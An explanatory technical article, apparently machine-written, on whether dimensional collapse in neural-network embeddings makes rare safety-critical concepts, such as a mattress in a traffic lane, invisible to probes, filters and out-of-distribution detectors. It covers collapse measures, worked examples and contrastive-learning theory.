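# Does dimensional collapse leave rare, safety-critical concepts out of learned embeddings?

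## Embeddings, collapse and what it means for a concept to be missing

Neural networks that classify images or text usually work in two stages. The encoder, a long stack of layers, turns the input into a fixed-length list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand. This list is called the embedding. A short final stage then uses the embedding to produce an answer. The embedding is a point in a space with one axis per number, and training moves inputs that call for the same answer near one another. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write the final stage of a classifier as *Wh*(*x*) + *b*, where *h*(*x*) is the embedding of image *x*, and the weights *W* and offsets *b* turn it into one score per class.

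Engineers reuse embeddings because training a good encoder takes a lot of computation, while building a tool that reads its output takes little. Such a tool receives only the embedding, not the original input. A detector for unfamiliar inputs may, for instance, measure how far a new embedding lies from the nearest training embeddings. A content filter may measure similarity, typically the cosine of the angle between a new text's embedding and the embeddings of known bad examples. A linear probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Engineers fit those weights on labelled examples while keeping the encoder frozen. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because they take a reading at one place in the network without disturbing it.

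Suppose an encoder trains on images from car cameras, and one image in 10,000 shows a mattress lying in the lane. That frequency is realistic. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at the self-driving company Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for unusual situations, including debris such as furniture. Their automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers threw out some 70% of those. The remaining 0.03% covers every kind of unusual situation, so one in 10,000 is, if anything, too high for mattresses alone.

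### The shape of a cloud of points

Take an encoder whose embeddings have only two numbers, and plot a few thousand of them on paper. They form a cloud. If the cloud is shaped like a cigar lying at a slant, position along the cigar varies a great deal and position across it hardly at all. The covariance matrix records this shape:

*C* = (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)ᵀ

where *z*ᵢ is the embedding of the *i*-th input, *z̄* is the average embedding and *N* is the number of inputs. The eigenvectors of *C* are the axes of the cigar, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. A round cloud has two equal eigenvalues, and a cigar has a large one and a small one. If the points fall exactly on a line, one eigenvalue is zero; if they all fall on one spot, both are. Nobody can draw the cloud for 2,048 numbers, but it still has 2,048 axes, and one can list their eigenvalues from largest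 to smallest. An axis with a very small eigenvalue is a low-variance direction.

*On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows these patterns in a real network. The researchers trained an encoder without labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave it a two-number output. Without safeguards, every output landed on the same point. When they forced each number to keep a fixed variance, the outputs spread along a line, and when they also forced the two numbers to be uncorrelated, the outputs filled the plane. Linear classifiers trained on features from the three networks reached 28.56%, 69.52% and 72.45% accuracy. Guessing gives 10%, and no classifier can beat guessing if every input has the same vector, so these classifiers must have used an earlier layer than the one plotted.

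Dimensional collapse can affect one layer of a network and not another. Self-supervised methods learn from unlabelled data, in many cases by matching altered copies of the same image. Many of them add a small network, the projector, to the encoder, compute the loss on the projector's output and discard the projector after training. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, trained a popular method of this type, SimCLR, and examined the projector's 128-number output. About 30 of the 128 eigenvalues had dropped to zero, according to Meta AI's *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022), which likens the result to a 3D sculpture pressed into a 2D drawing. But the 2,048-number vector before the projector, which other tools read, collapsed only when Jing and colleagues trained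 without a projector. Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, also place the collapse after the projector and not before it. Jing and colleagues call the projector's output the "embedding" and the vector before it the "representation". Below, "embedding" means the vector that tools read.

### Several things called collapse

In complete collapse, every input maps to one point. In dimensional collapse, embeddings vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, so many eigenvalues are near zero. Hua and colleagues gave this name to the case where embeddings lie along a line. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) identifies dimensional collapse by a drop in effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in use. *Learning to Compress* (2025) reports that it occurs in text embeddings made from language models as well as in images.

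Neural collapse occurs in training with labels. Papyan and colleagues found that when training continues long after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training images, the embeddings of each class converge to a single point and the class points spread out as evenly as geometry allows. Ten evenly spread points span only nine dimensions, so a network with hundreds of coordinates and ten classes also undergoes dimensional collapse. In these experiments, which used equally large classes, accuracy on new images and resistance to small perturbations improved during the collapse, so collapse alone does not prove damage.

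Minority collapse happens when classes are very unequal in size. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, showed that past a certain imbalance the classifier's weight vectors for the rare classes merge into one. In a simulation in *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), with classes of 2,000, 495, 495 and 10 examples, the vector for the smallest class shrank to zero. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses the similar term "model collapse" for a different subject, the decay of generative models that train on generated data.

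### The worry as an argument

The case for expecting trouble with rare hazards has four steps.

1. Training rewards what is frequent.
2. A rare concept contributes little to the variance of the embeddings.
3. Training shrinks low-variance directions, in the extreme to nothing.
4. Tools that read the embedding therefore miss rare hazards.

Step 1 depends on the loss being an average over training examples. The mattress images together carry one ten-thousandth of the weight in that average, and if training uses random batches of 256 images, only about one batch in forty contains a mattress. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, analyze how this rarity affects the gradient, the estimate of how to adjust the network's parameters. If ordinary images add only noise to that estimate, its variance is at least 10^*r* times what it would be with their contributions set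 to zero, where *r* is minus the base-10 logarithm of the event's frequency. For the mattress, *r* is 4 and the factor is 10,000.

Liu and Feng acknowledge that the assumptions behind that figure are strong. Ordinary driving teaches an encoder plenty about roads and objects. They also assume that rare and ordinary images produce gradients of the same typical size, but an image the network gets wrong usually produces a larger gradient than one it already handles well. The section "How supervised training merges or erases rare classes" covers how unequal the classes must be before the embedding loses the rare ones.

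Step 2 follows from the formula for variance. If a feature is present in a share *p* of images and moves the embedding a distance *a* along some direction, it adds *p*(1 − *p*)*a*² to the variance in that direction. A feature present in half of all images adds 0.25*a*². The mattress adds 0.0001*a*², which is 2,500 times less. To add as much variance, it would have to move the embedding 50 times as far, which is possible in principle. "How collapse is measured, and what the measures miss" covers how such small contributions affect the usual statistics.

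Step 3 does not follow from the first two. Jing and colleagues trace the loss of directions to heavy alteration of the training images and to the tendency of multi-layer networks to settle on solutions that use few directions. Neither cause involves rarity. Rare concepts may still lie in the lost directions, but that is an empirical question. The sections on self-supervised and supervised training examine it through the mechanisms of training, and "How trained encoders perform on rare classes and concepts" examines it through measured results.

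The inference in step 4 is the most doubtful part of the argument, because a direction that has shrunk can still carry information. "Rare features that stay readable at low variance" tests that inference directly. The sections on out-of-distribution detectors, narrow training data and content filters cover what particular tools do with the directions that remain.

### Erased, faint or ignored

A concept is erased if no function of the embedding, however complex, can determine whether the concept was present. In the mattress example, blocked and clear lanes would produce the same distribution of vectors. No later processing could then tell them apart, because processing a signal never adds information to it, as Alain and Bengio point out. Detecting the mattress would require a different encoder or going back to the image.

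A concept is faint if a trained readout can recover it even though it contributes almost nothing to variance or distance. For example, if the embeddings of ordinary images vary independently along 100 directions, with variance 1 in each, two random images typically lie 14.14 units apart, give or take 1. Suppose a mattress shifts an image's embedding by one unit along a further direction, in which ordinary images have a standard deviation of only 0.1. A readout trained on this direction can easily detect the mattress, because the shift is ten standard deviations. But the typical distance to an ordinary image grows only from 14.14 to 14.18, which is far less than the normal scatter, so a tool that measures plain distance would barely register the change.

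A tool can also ignore a concept that is present in the embedding, even prominently, because the tool's rule gives no weight to the direction that represents the concept. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which subtle differences in how a hospital takes its images can lower a classifier's accuracy without setting off a distance-based alarm. If the classifier and the alarm use the same embedding, the differences must have changed that embedding in a way the alarm's distance measure did not detect. In this case, the tool has to change, but the encoder can stay as it is.

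Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a formal version of these distinctions. They define the information that *X* holds about *Y* relative to a family *V* of permitted predictors:

*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y* | ∅) − *H*_V(*Y* | *X*)

Each *H* is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in *V* can reach, without *X* in the first term and given *X* in the second. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher, from which a reader with unlimited computing power could learn everything about the enemy's plans and anyone else could learn almost nothing. An erased concept scores zero even when *V* contains every possible function. A faint concept scores well when *V* is the family of linear probes, and an ignored concept scores near zero for the one rule that the tool applies.

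In practice, erasure is much easier to rule out than to establish. If a probe finds mattresses in fresh images, the information is in the embeddings. But a probe can fail even when the information is there, because the relation is not linear or because there were too few examples to train on. A set of 100,000 images contains about ten mattresses, which is very few for fitting hundreds of weights.

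### Rare, absent and harmful

Hazards that are rare in the training data pose a different problem from hazards that are absent from it. Training puts some pressure, however slight, on the encoder to respond to a mattress that appears once in 10,000 images. It puts none on the encoder to respond to an object that never appears, so the way such an object is embedded is a by-product of learning other things. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, is a tool for absent hazards. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines an OOD input as one from outside the training distribution whose label is not among the training labels. By that definition, a mattress that is in the training set under the label "road" is in-distribution, and a detector that doesn't flag it is working correctly.

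When rare things have their own labels, detectors tend to mistake them for unknown objects, which is the opposite of the error the worry predicts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, found that models trained on very unequal classes struggle to tell rare training classes from foreign inputs, so the rare classes are prone to false alarms. Feng and Ge (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, still treat this confusion as a central obstacle. It is tolerable for a car to report a mattress as "unknown object ahead", but step 4 is about the intolerable error of reporting "clear road".

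An ordinary training loss also doesn't account for harm. Unless an engineer sets the weights by hand, it penalizes missing the mattress as much as missing a parked bicycle. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example, a chest X-ray model that detects pneumothorax, which is air around the lung that can kill if untreated. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.87 overall. In 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set, the patient already had a chest drain, the usual treatment. The AUC was 0.94 on those images but 0.77 on images of untreated patients, who were in danger.

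This is good evidence that an average can hide the dangerous cases, but weak evidence for dimensional collapse. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the drain, a conspicuous object that goes with the diagnosis. Their other results also count against a simple link between rarity and failure. In a collection of bone X-rays, images with metal implants made up only 11% of the abnormal cases and had an AUC of 0.98. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% but had an AUC of 0.76, because its signs are subtle and its labels unreliable. A rare object can be easy to learn if it looks distinctive, which may well be true of a mattress in a traffic lane.

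Manually giving dangerous cases more weight helps only where someone has identified them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which medical systems fail do not always match the patient records available to developers, who cannot reweight a group that those records do not identify.

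## How collapse is measured, and what the measures miss

Most measures of collapse need no labels, so an engineer can compute them without first identifying any hazards. Nearly all of them summarize the spectrum of the covariance matrix, which is the set of its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. Jing and colleagues plot the spectrum from largest to smallest on a logarithmic scale, where collapsed directions appear as a steep drop at the end of the curve. A plot is enough to judge one encoder, but comparing hundreds of training runs requires a single number for each.

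### Counting the directions in use

The participation ratio is

*PR* = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If *k* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it comes out as exactly *k*. Effective rank does the same by another route. It turns each eigenvalue into a share of the total variance, *q*ᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ, and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

*r*_eff = exp(−Σ *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ)

The two differ when the spectrum is uneven, because squaring gives the large eigenvalues more influence on the participation ratio.

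*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure of the same name for judging self-supervised encoders. It applies the entropy formula to the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the embeddings, instead of to the covariance eigenvalues. When the embeddings average to zero, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues, so directions with little variance count for more. For example, an elongated two-dimensional cloud with variances 9 and 1 has a participation ratio of 1.22, an effective rank of 1.38 and a RankMe of 1.75. For a round cloud, all three equal 2. RankMe does not subtract the average embedding first, so an average far from zero also counts as a direction.

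The power-law exponent α describes how quickly the spectrum falls. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) found that the eigenvalues of many image networks roughly follow λᵢ ∝ *i*^(−α). With α = 1 the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with α = 2 it is a hundredth. Researchers estimate α by fitting a straight line to a log-log plot of the eigenvalues against their positions. The estimate depends on which part of the spectrum they fit.

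### Uniformity and spread within classes

Some measures compare the whole cloud of embeddings with an ideal shape. An older uniformity metric averages exp(−2‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖²) over all pairs of embeddings and takes the logarithm. *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a flaw in this metric. Appending any number of zeros to every embedding leaves all the distances, and therefore the metric, unchanged. In the paper's simulations, even setting 80% of the coordinates to zero hardly changed the metric.

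Their replacement uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least cost of moving one distribution onto another. They scale each embedding to length 1, treat the cloud as Gaussian, and measure its distance from a Gaussian that has variance 1/*m* in each of *m* directions:

*W*₂ = √(‖*μ*‖² + 1 + tr Σ − (2/√*m*) tr Σ^½)

Here *μ* is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix. tr Σ is the total variance, and tr Σ^½ is the sum of the standard deviations along the embeddings' principal axes. A lower *W*₂ is better. If every input maps to one point, *W*₂ is √2, or about 1.41.

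With class labels, one can also split the covariance into a part between the class averages and a part within classes. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, compute the within-class share of the total variance:

ρ_within = tr Σ_within / tr Σ

NC1, the first property of neural collapse, is the disappearance of within-class variation. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on eight narrow image collections, such as tissue slides and satellite photographs. In six collections, the effective rank after training was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, and in five of those six, the within-class share of variation was at most 0.07. A collection of rock photographs, whose classes vary a lot internally, had a within-class share of 0.895 and an effective rank about 62 times the number of classes.

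### What the measures predict

Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 encoders trained with five self-supervised methods. When they chose training settings by the highest RankMe instead of by labelled results, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was on average less than half a percentage point lower. They found that high rank is necessary for good performance but not sufficient, and they advise comparing only runs of the same method.

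The theoretical argument for RankMe is that a linear readout cannot have a much higher rank than the embeddings it reads. If the labels form a matrix *Y* with one row per image and one column per class, with a 1 marking the correct class, then a readout of rank *R* has a squared error of at least the sum of the squared singular values of *Y* beyond the *R* largest. These squared singular values are the class sizes. If "mattress" is a class with 10 images out of 100,000, the bound allows an encoder that is one direction short to lose the mattress class while adding only 10 units of squared error out of 100,000. So even in RankMe's own theory, the direction a rare class needs has almost no effect on the error bound.

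The case for using α rests partly on results about linear regression with infinitely many features. In that setting, a model can fit noisy training data and still predict well only if α is 1. α is also close to 1 in recordings from mouse visual cortex. Ghosh and colleagues found that networks with α close to 1 did better on new tasks, across several architectures and training methods.

That finding did not hold up in a larger comparison. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, computed seven label-free measures for 260 vision models and correlated them with the accuracy of linear readouts on six datasets. Among models with α below 1, accuracy tended to fall as α rose toward 1, with rank correlations between −0.32 and −0.54 on three datasets. Across all the models, RankMe's correlations with accuracy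 ranged from 0.09 to 0.46. RankMe did much better within single families of architectures, where its correlation with accuracy was significant in 23 of 24 cases and reached 0.94 in one. But among the 32 self-supervised models, the kind RankMe was designed for, the correlation was significant on only two of the six datasets. Unlike in the original tests, Arputharaj and colleagues computed RankMe before the projector, because public model collections rarely include one.

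Intrinsic dimension was the most consistent predictor of accuracy in their study, and low values went with high accuracy. This does not contradict the results for rank, because the two measure different things. A wire bent through all three directions of a room has an intrinsic dimension of one, because it is a line, but a rank of three, because it extends in three directions. Intrinsic dimension is estimated from the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbors.

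Other evidence on rank is just as mixed. *LiDAR* (2023), which is unrelated to the laser sensors on cars, introduced a variant of effective rank that compares groups of related inputs. It improved on RankMe in most experiments, but in some its correlation with probe accuracy was negative. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that text embeddings can lose many of their dimensions with little harm on some tasks. By contrast, *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* found that image networks using more dimensions better predicted activity in high-level visual areas of monkeys and humans.

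Rank is thus a reasonable way to compare encoders only when they are similar. Even if it correlated perfectly with accuracy, it would be a poor measure of how well an encoder handles rare hazards, because accuracy is an average over test images. If one image in 10,000 contains a mattress, getting every mattress wrong lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

### A mattress in 512 dimensions

A concept that is present in a share *p* of inputs and shifts the embedding a distance δ along one direction adds *p*(1 − *p*)δ² to the variance along that direction. Its contribution averages *p*δ and the square of its contribution averages *p*δ², so the variance it adds is *p*δ² − *p*²δ². This assumes that the concept occurs independently of whatever else varies along that direction.

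In an invented example, an encoder outputs 512 numbers per image. Ordinary images have variance 1 along each of 100 directions and 0.0001 along each of the other 412, so the total variance is 100.0412. Mattresses appear in one image in 10,000 and shift the embedding by 0.5 along one of the low-variance directions. This adds 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 0.25, or about 0.000025, to the total variance, an increase of about one part in four million.

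| Measure | Without mattresses | Change when mattresses are added |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 100.08 | +0.00005 |
| Effective rank | 100.42 | +0.0002 |
| RankMe, with the average subtracted | 124.93 | +0.006 |
| Power-law exponent α, fitted from the 10th to the 460th eigenvalue | 3.73 | +0.0004 |
| Wasserstein distance *W*₂, with total variance scaled to 1 | 1.039 | −0.000005 |

Because of the square roots, RankMe changes more than effective rank does, but still by only one part in 20,000. α changes the most in proportion, by about one part in 9,000. If the mattress images carry the label "road", they raise the within-class share by about one four-millionth, so a share of 0.07 is possible whether mattresses are perfectly readable or have vanished. Intrinsic dimension depends on each image's nearest neighbors, and for 9,999 images in 10,000 those neighbors are other ordinary images.

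In practice, sampling error would hide even these changes. Garrido and colleagues compute RankMe from 25,600 images, and a sample of that size would include two or three mattresses. If the ordinary embeddings are Gaussian, the effective rank varies by about 0.004 between random samples of that size, which is about seventeen times the mattress's effect.

Yet a probe along the mattress direction can separate mattress images from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Ordinary images have a standard deviation of 0.01 along that direction, and a mattress shifts an image by 0.5, or 50 standard deviations. The effective rank of this encoder would differ by 0.0002 from that of an encoder that had erased mattresses.

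A higher effective rank can accompany a worse encoder. Suppose a change to the training adds noise to the 412 faint directions, raising the variance of each from 0.0001 to 0.25. The effective rank climbs from 100 to 410, an apparent reduction in collapse. But the standard deviation along the mattress's direction is now 0.5, so the mattress is only one standard deviation from ordinary images. With a threshold that gives one false alarm per 10,000 ordinary images, a probe would catch about one mattress in 300.

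### A feature lost while the rank rose

Something similar has happened in real training. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small encoders on synthetic images generated from three known factors, two controlling a pattern's shape and one its energy. Because the factors were known, Kakati could fit a linear readout for each at every saved stage of training and check how well it predicted that factor in new images. The training method, a reduced version of LeJEPA, rewards matching outputs for two renderings of the same pattern and pushes the outputs toward a standard normal distribution.

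In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the encoder learned the factors and then abruptly lost part of what it had learned. None of the nine regained its peak, even though the training loss kept falling. Kakati examined 13 declining runs in detail. RankMe rose in all of them, and in 11 it still rose after the average embedding was subtracted. Nearly every run lost the same combination of the three factors, while other combinations stayed readable.

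Kakati tracked eleven label-free signals, including RankMe and α. Eight of them gave better scores to declining runs than to comparable runs that had not declined. The stage of training with the highest RankMe always fell at or after the start of the decline, and choosing it lowered *R*², the share of a factor's variation that the readouts explain, by a median of 0.21. Automatic alarms for sudden changes did little better, and the best one went off in time in 9 of 26 declines.

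The experiments used small encoders and one kind of artificial image, and the decline did not always occur. With the regularization strength that LeJEPA's developers recommend, three of ten runs declined, and a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, did not decline. Kakati also notes that failing to read information out of an embedding does not prove that the information is gone. Still, the lost combination varied in every image. If the usual signals can improve while an encoder loses something that common, there is little reason to expect them to reveal the loss of rare objects such as mattresses.

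### Measures that register a rare concept

Kakati's readouts detected the loss because each was fitted to a named factor. The same approach works for a rare concept, but it requires labelled examples, so someone must have already thought of the hazard.

One option is to measure the share of variance that the named concept explains. This share is *p*(1 − *p*)δ² divided by the total variance, where δ is the distance between the average embedding with the concept and the average without it. In the 512-dimension example the share is one four-millionth, a measure of how faint the concept is. Along the concept's own direction the share is 20%, since mattresses supply 0.000025 of the 0.000125 variance there. However, δ is hard to estimate from few examples. An average of ten mattress embeddings misses the true average by about 3.2 units through chance alone, more than six times the shift of 0.5.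 Reducing that error to the size of the shift would take about 400 mattress images.

A probe can work with far fewer images if it takes the spectrum into account. Suppose an engineer has ten mattress images and plenty of ordinary ones. A probe that scores new images along the difference between the two averages separates them by only 0.08 standard deviations, because chance differences in the 100 strong directions outweigh the real one. Linear discriminant analysis, which first rescales every direction to equal variance, separates them by about 49 standard deviations with the same ten images.

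Accuracy is a useless score here, because when 100 of a million images contain a mattress, a probe that always predicts "no mattress" is right 99.99% of the time. A better score is recall, the share of mattresses found, at a fixed false-positive rate, which must be lower for rarer concepts. At a rate of 1%, a probe that finds 90 of the 100 mattresses also raises about 10,000 false alarms. If it still finds 90 at a rate of 0.01%, it raises about 100, roughly one for each mattress found.

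A probe can recover a concept from the embedding that the tool in use misses. To check for this, the engineer can run the tool at its working threshold and record its recall separately for each concept, such as mattresses, ladders and fallen cyclists. If a probe detects mattresses but the tool doesn't, the concept is either faint in the embedding or ignored by the tool, and changing the tool may be enough to fix the problem. Pooled recall would hide such failures, because a common hazard that the tool handles well would outweigh the rare ones. However, separate recall figures rest on few examples, so a tool that detects all ten mattresses in a test set could still have a true recall as low as 74%, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

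## How self-supervised training removes directions

Nobody will ever label most of the images from six million miles of driving, so a carmaker has good reason to train its encoder without labels. One common method is contrastive training, which makes two randomly altered copies of each image in a batch, using alterations called augmentations, such as cropping, blurring or shifting the colors. Training then adjusts the encoder so that it gives the two copies of an image similar embeddings and copies of different images very different ones.

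The usual loss for this task is InfoNCE. Jing and colleagues write it as

*L* = −Σᵢ log [ exp(−‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ′‖²/2) / ( exp(−‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ′‖²/2) + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖²/2) ) ]

where *z*ᵢ and *z*ᵢ′ are the vectors of the two copies of image *i*, and *z*ⱼ is the vector of another image in the batch. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner for image *i* out of all the candidates. If every vector were the same and there were 4,096 candidates, each fraction would be 1/4,096 and the loss would be 8.3 per image. The encoder can only do better by separating images, so InfoNCE prevents complete collapse. Most practical versions replace the distance with cosine similarity and divide it by a temperature, which, as Balestriero and colleagues explain, controls how sharp the resulting probabilities are.

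InfoNCE does not prevent dimensional collapse, because an encoder may be able to match the copies using only some of its directions.

### Directions with more noise than signal

Jing and colleagues identified two mechanisms of dimensional collapse. They studied the first in the simplest possible encoder, a single linear layer *z* = *Wx*, where *x* is the input and *W* a matrix of weights. If this encoder trains on InfoNCE in very small steps, its weights follow

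d*W*/d*t* = *WX*, with *X* = Σ₀ − Σ₁

Σ₀ = Σ α_ij (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)ᵀ

Σ₁ = Σ (1 − α_ii)(*x*ᵢ′ − *x*ᵢ)(*x*ᵢ′ − *x*ᵢ)ᵀ

Σ₀ measures how much images differ from one another in each direction, and Σ₁ measures how much the two copies of one image differ. The weight α_ij is the probability that the loss assigns to candidate *j* as the partner of image *i*, and α_ii is the probability of the true partner.

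If *X* stays fixed, the weights along an eigenvector of *X* with eigenvalue *x* are multiplied by e^(*xt*) after time *t*. After ten units of time, an eigenvalue of 0.5 makes them about 148 times as large, and −0.5 shrinks them by the same factor. The encoder therefore stretches the directions in which different images vary more than augmented copies of the same image do, and shrinks the others toward zero. If color shifts change an image's tint more than tint varies between images, the encoder loses the tint. In a simulation with 16 input directions, Jing and colleagues added noise to eight of them, and strong noise made singular values of the weight matrix vanish. Their proof covers only linear encoders. They expect strong augmentation to have a similar effect on nonlinear encoders, but what counts as strong is harder to define there.

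Discarding information in this way is often intentional. Balestriero and colleagues point out that the choice of augmentations determines what the encoder learns to ignore, and that color changes help with many classification tasks but not with all other tasks. *On Learning Discriminative Features from Synthesized Data for Self-Supervised Fine-Grained Visual Recognition* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that deliberately collapses low-variance coordinates. It adds noise to those coordinates, turns the altered vector back into an image, and trains the encoder to ignore the difference. Together with a second technique for finding unimportant coordinates, this raised accuracy on photographs of 100 aircraft types from 51.13% to 55.28%. The aircraft collection has only 6,667 training images, too few to show what happens to a concept that appears once in 10,000 images. Such a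 concept could easily end up in the coordinates that the method adds noise to.

Jing and colleagues do not discuss rarity, but the following calculation extends their equation to a rare concept. Suppose a mattress shifts the input by a distance *a* along a direction in which ordinary images do not vary. Early in training, all pairs have about equal weight, so Σ₀ in this direction is the average squared difference between two images, 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*², where *p* is the share of images with a mattress. If the augmentation adds noise to one of the two copies, the direction shrinks once the variance of the noise exceeds Σ₀. This takes noise with a standard deviation of 0.71*a* for a feature present in half of all images, but only 0.014*a* for a mattress present in one image in 10,000. If an engineer strengthens the augmentation, the rarest concepts therefore disappear first.

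This result depends on adding the noise to only one copy. SimCLR alters both copies independently, so the noise also makes different images differ more. With equal weights, the noise then cancels out of *X*, which reduces to twice the covariance between the two copies. Along the mattress direction this is 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*², which is small but positive. If the alteration is cropping, and each crop keeps the mattress in view with probability *q*, the figure becomes 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*²*a*², which is also positive however rare mattresses are. At the start of training, then, rarity slows the direction's growth but does not make it shrink, though the balance can change later as the weights become unequal.

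### Why weak directions lag

Slow growth matters more in deeper networks, which is the second mechanism. Jing and colleagues added a second linear layer, so that *z* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*, and kept the augmentation weak enough for *X* to have no negative eigenvalues. They showed that the two layers come into alignment during training, each direction of one feeding a single direction of the other. Once aligned, the singular values σ₁ and σ₂ of a matched pair follow

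dσ₁/d*t* = σ₁σ₂²*x* and dσ₂/d*t* = σ₂σ₁²*x*

where *x* is now the strength of the signal in *X* along that direction. If the two values start out equal, both equations become dσ/d*t* = σ³*x*. A direction that starts small therefore grows very slowly at first, and a weak signal slows it further.

For example, suppose two directions start at σ = 0.1, one with a signal of 1 and the other with a signal of 0.1. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached only 0.105. In a one-layer network, where growth is proportional to σ rather than σ³, the second would have reached 0.126 by then. Jing and colleagues also found in small experiments that adding layers increased the number of collapsed directions, with or without nonlinear steps between the layers.

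Solving the equation gives the time needed to grow from σ₀ to σ:

*t* = (1/σ₀² − 1/σ²) / 2*x*

The time needed to learn a rare concept is inversely proportional to its signal, which is 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² in the extension above. A concept that is ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as long to learn from the same starting point. A mattress takes 2,500 times as long to learn as a feature that shifts the input equally far but appears in half of all images.

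In this model, the weak directions never reach zero, so a concept that lags behind is faint rather than erased. But in real training, weak directions don't have unlimited time to catch up. For each image, the weights in each of Σ₀ and Σ₁ add up to 1 − α_ii, which approaches zero as the encoder gets better at finding the partner. Once the strong directions are good enough for matching, little signal is left for the weak ones.

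### The spectrum of a trained encoder

Jing and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with SimCLR for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet, and found that roughly 30 of the 128 directions in the projector's output had collapsed. ImageNet's classes are about equally large, so rare classes can hardly be the cause.

Training with a projector improved the embedding that precedes it. A linear probe on the embedding classified 51.5% of ImageNet images correctly after training without a projector, 61.1% with a linear projector and 66.5% with a two-layer nonlinear one. A likely reason is that most of the collapse then happens in the projector rather than the embedding. Balestriero and colleagues add that the projector keeps the encoder from becoming fully insensitive to the augmentations, which helps on tasks that need information the encoder would otherwise ignore.

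In another experiment, Jing and colleagues removed the projector and applied the loss to only part of the embedding. A probe on the whole embedding reached 62.7% accuracy, compared with 47.9% for a probe on only the part to which the loss was applied. The rest of the embedding must have picked up useful information through earlier layers, even though the loss was not applied to it directly. So if information about mattresses is missing from the projector's 128 outputs, it may still be present in the embedding. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain why nonlinear projectors work so well.

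### Rare but well-separated clusters

A different theory of contrastive learning suggests that rarity need not matter at all. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, imagine a graph whose points are all possible augmented images, or views. The edge between two views *x* and *x*′ has a weight *w*_xx′, the probability that augmenting a random image twice produces that pair. The total weight of the edges at *x* is *w*_x. Dividing by these totals gives the normalized matrix

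*Ā*_xx′ = *w*_xx′ / √(*w*_x *w*_x′)

The researchers then propose a loss that resembles InfoNCE:

*L*(*f*) = −2 E[*f*(*x*)ᵀ*f*(*x*⁺)] + E[(*f*(*x*)ᵀ*f*(*x*⁻))²]

Here *x* and *x*⁺ are views of the same image, *x*⁻ is an independently drawn view, and *f* is the encoder. They prove that minimizing this loss amounts to finding the top *k* eigenvectors of *Ā*, where *k* is the number of embedding dimensions.

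HaoChen and colleagues do not single out rare classes, but with their normalization, rarity does not lower the eigenvalue of a cluster that has no edges to other views. Suppose the views that show a mattress form such a cluster, and a list assigns √*w*_x to each view in the cluster and zero to all others. Multiplying this list by *Ā* returns the same list, because all the edges of a view in the cluster stay inside it and their weights add up to *w*_x. The list is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, the largest possible, whether the cluster contains half of all views or one in 10,000.

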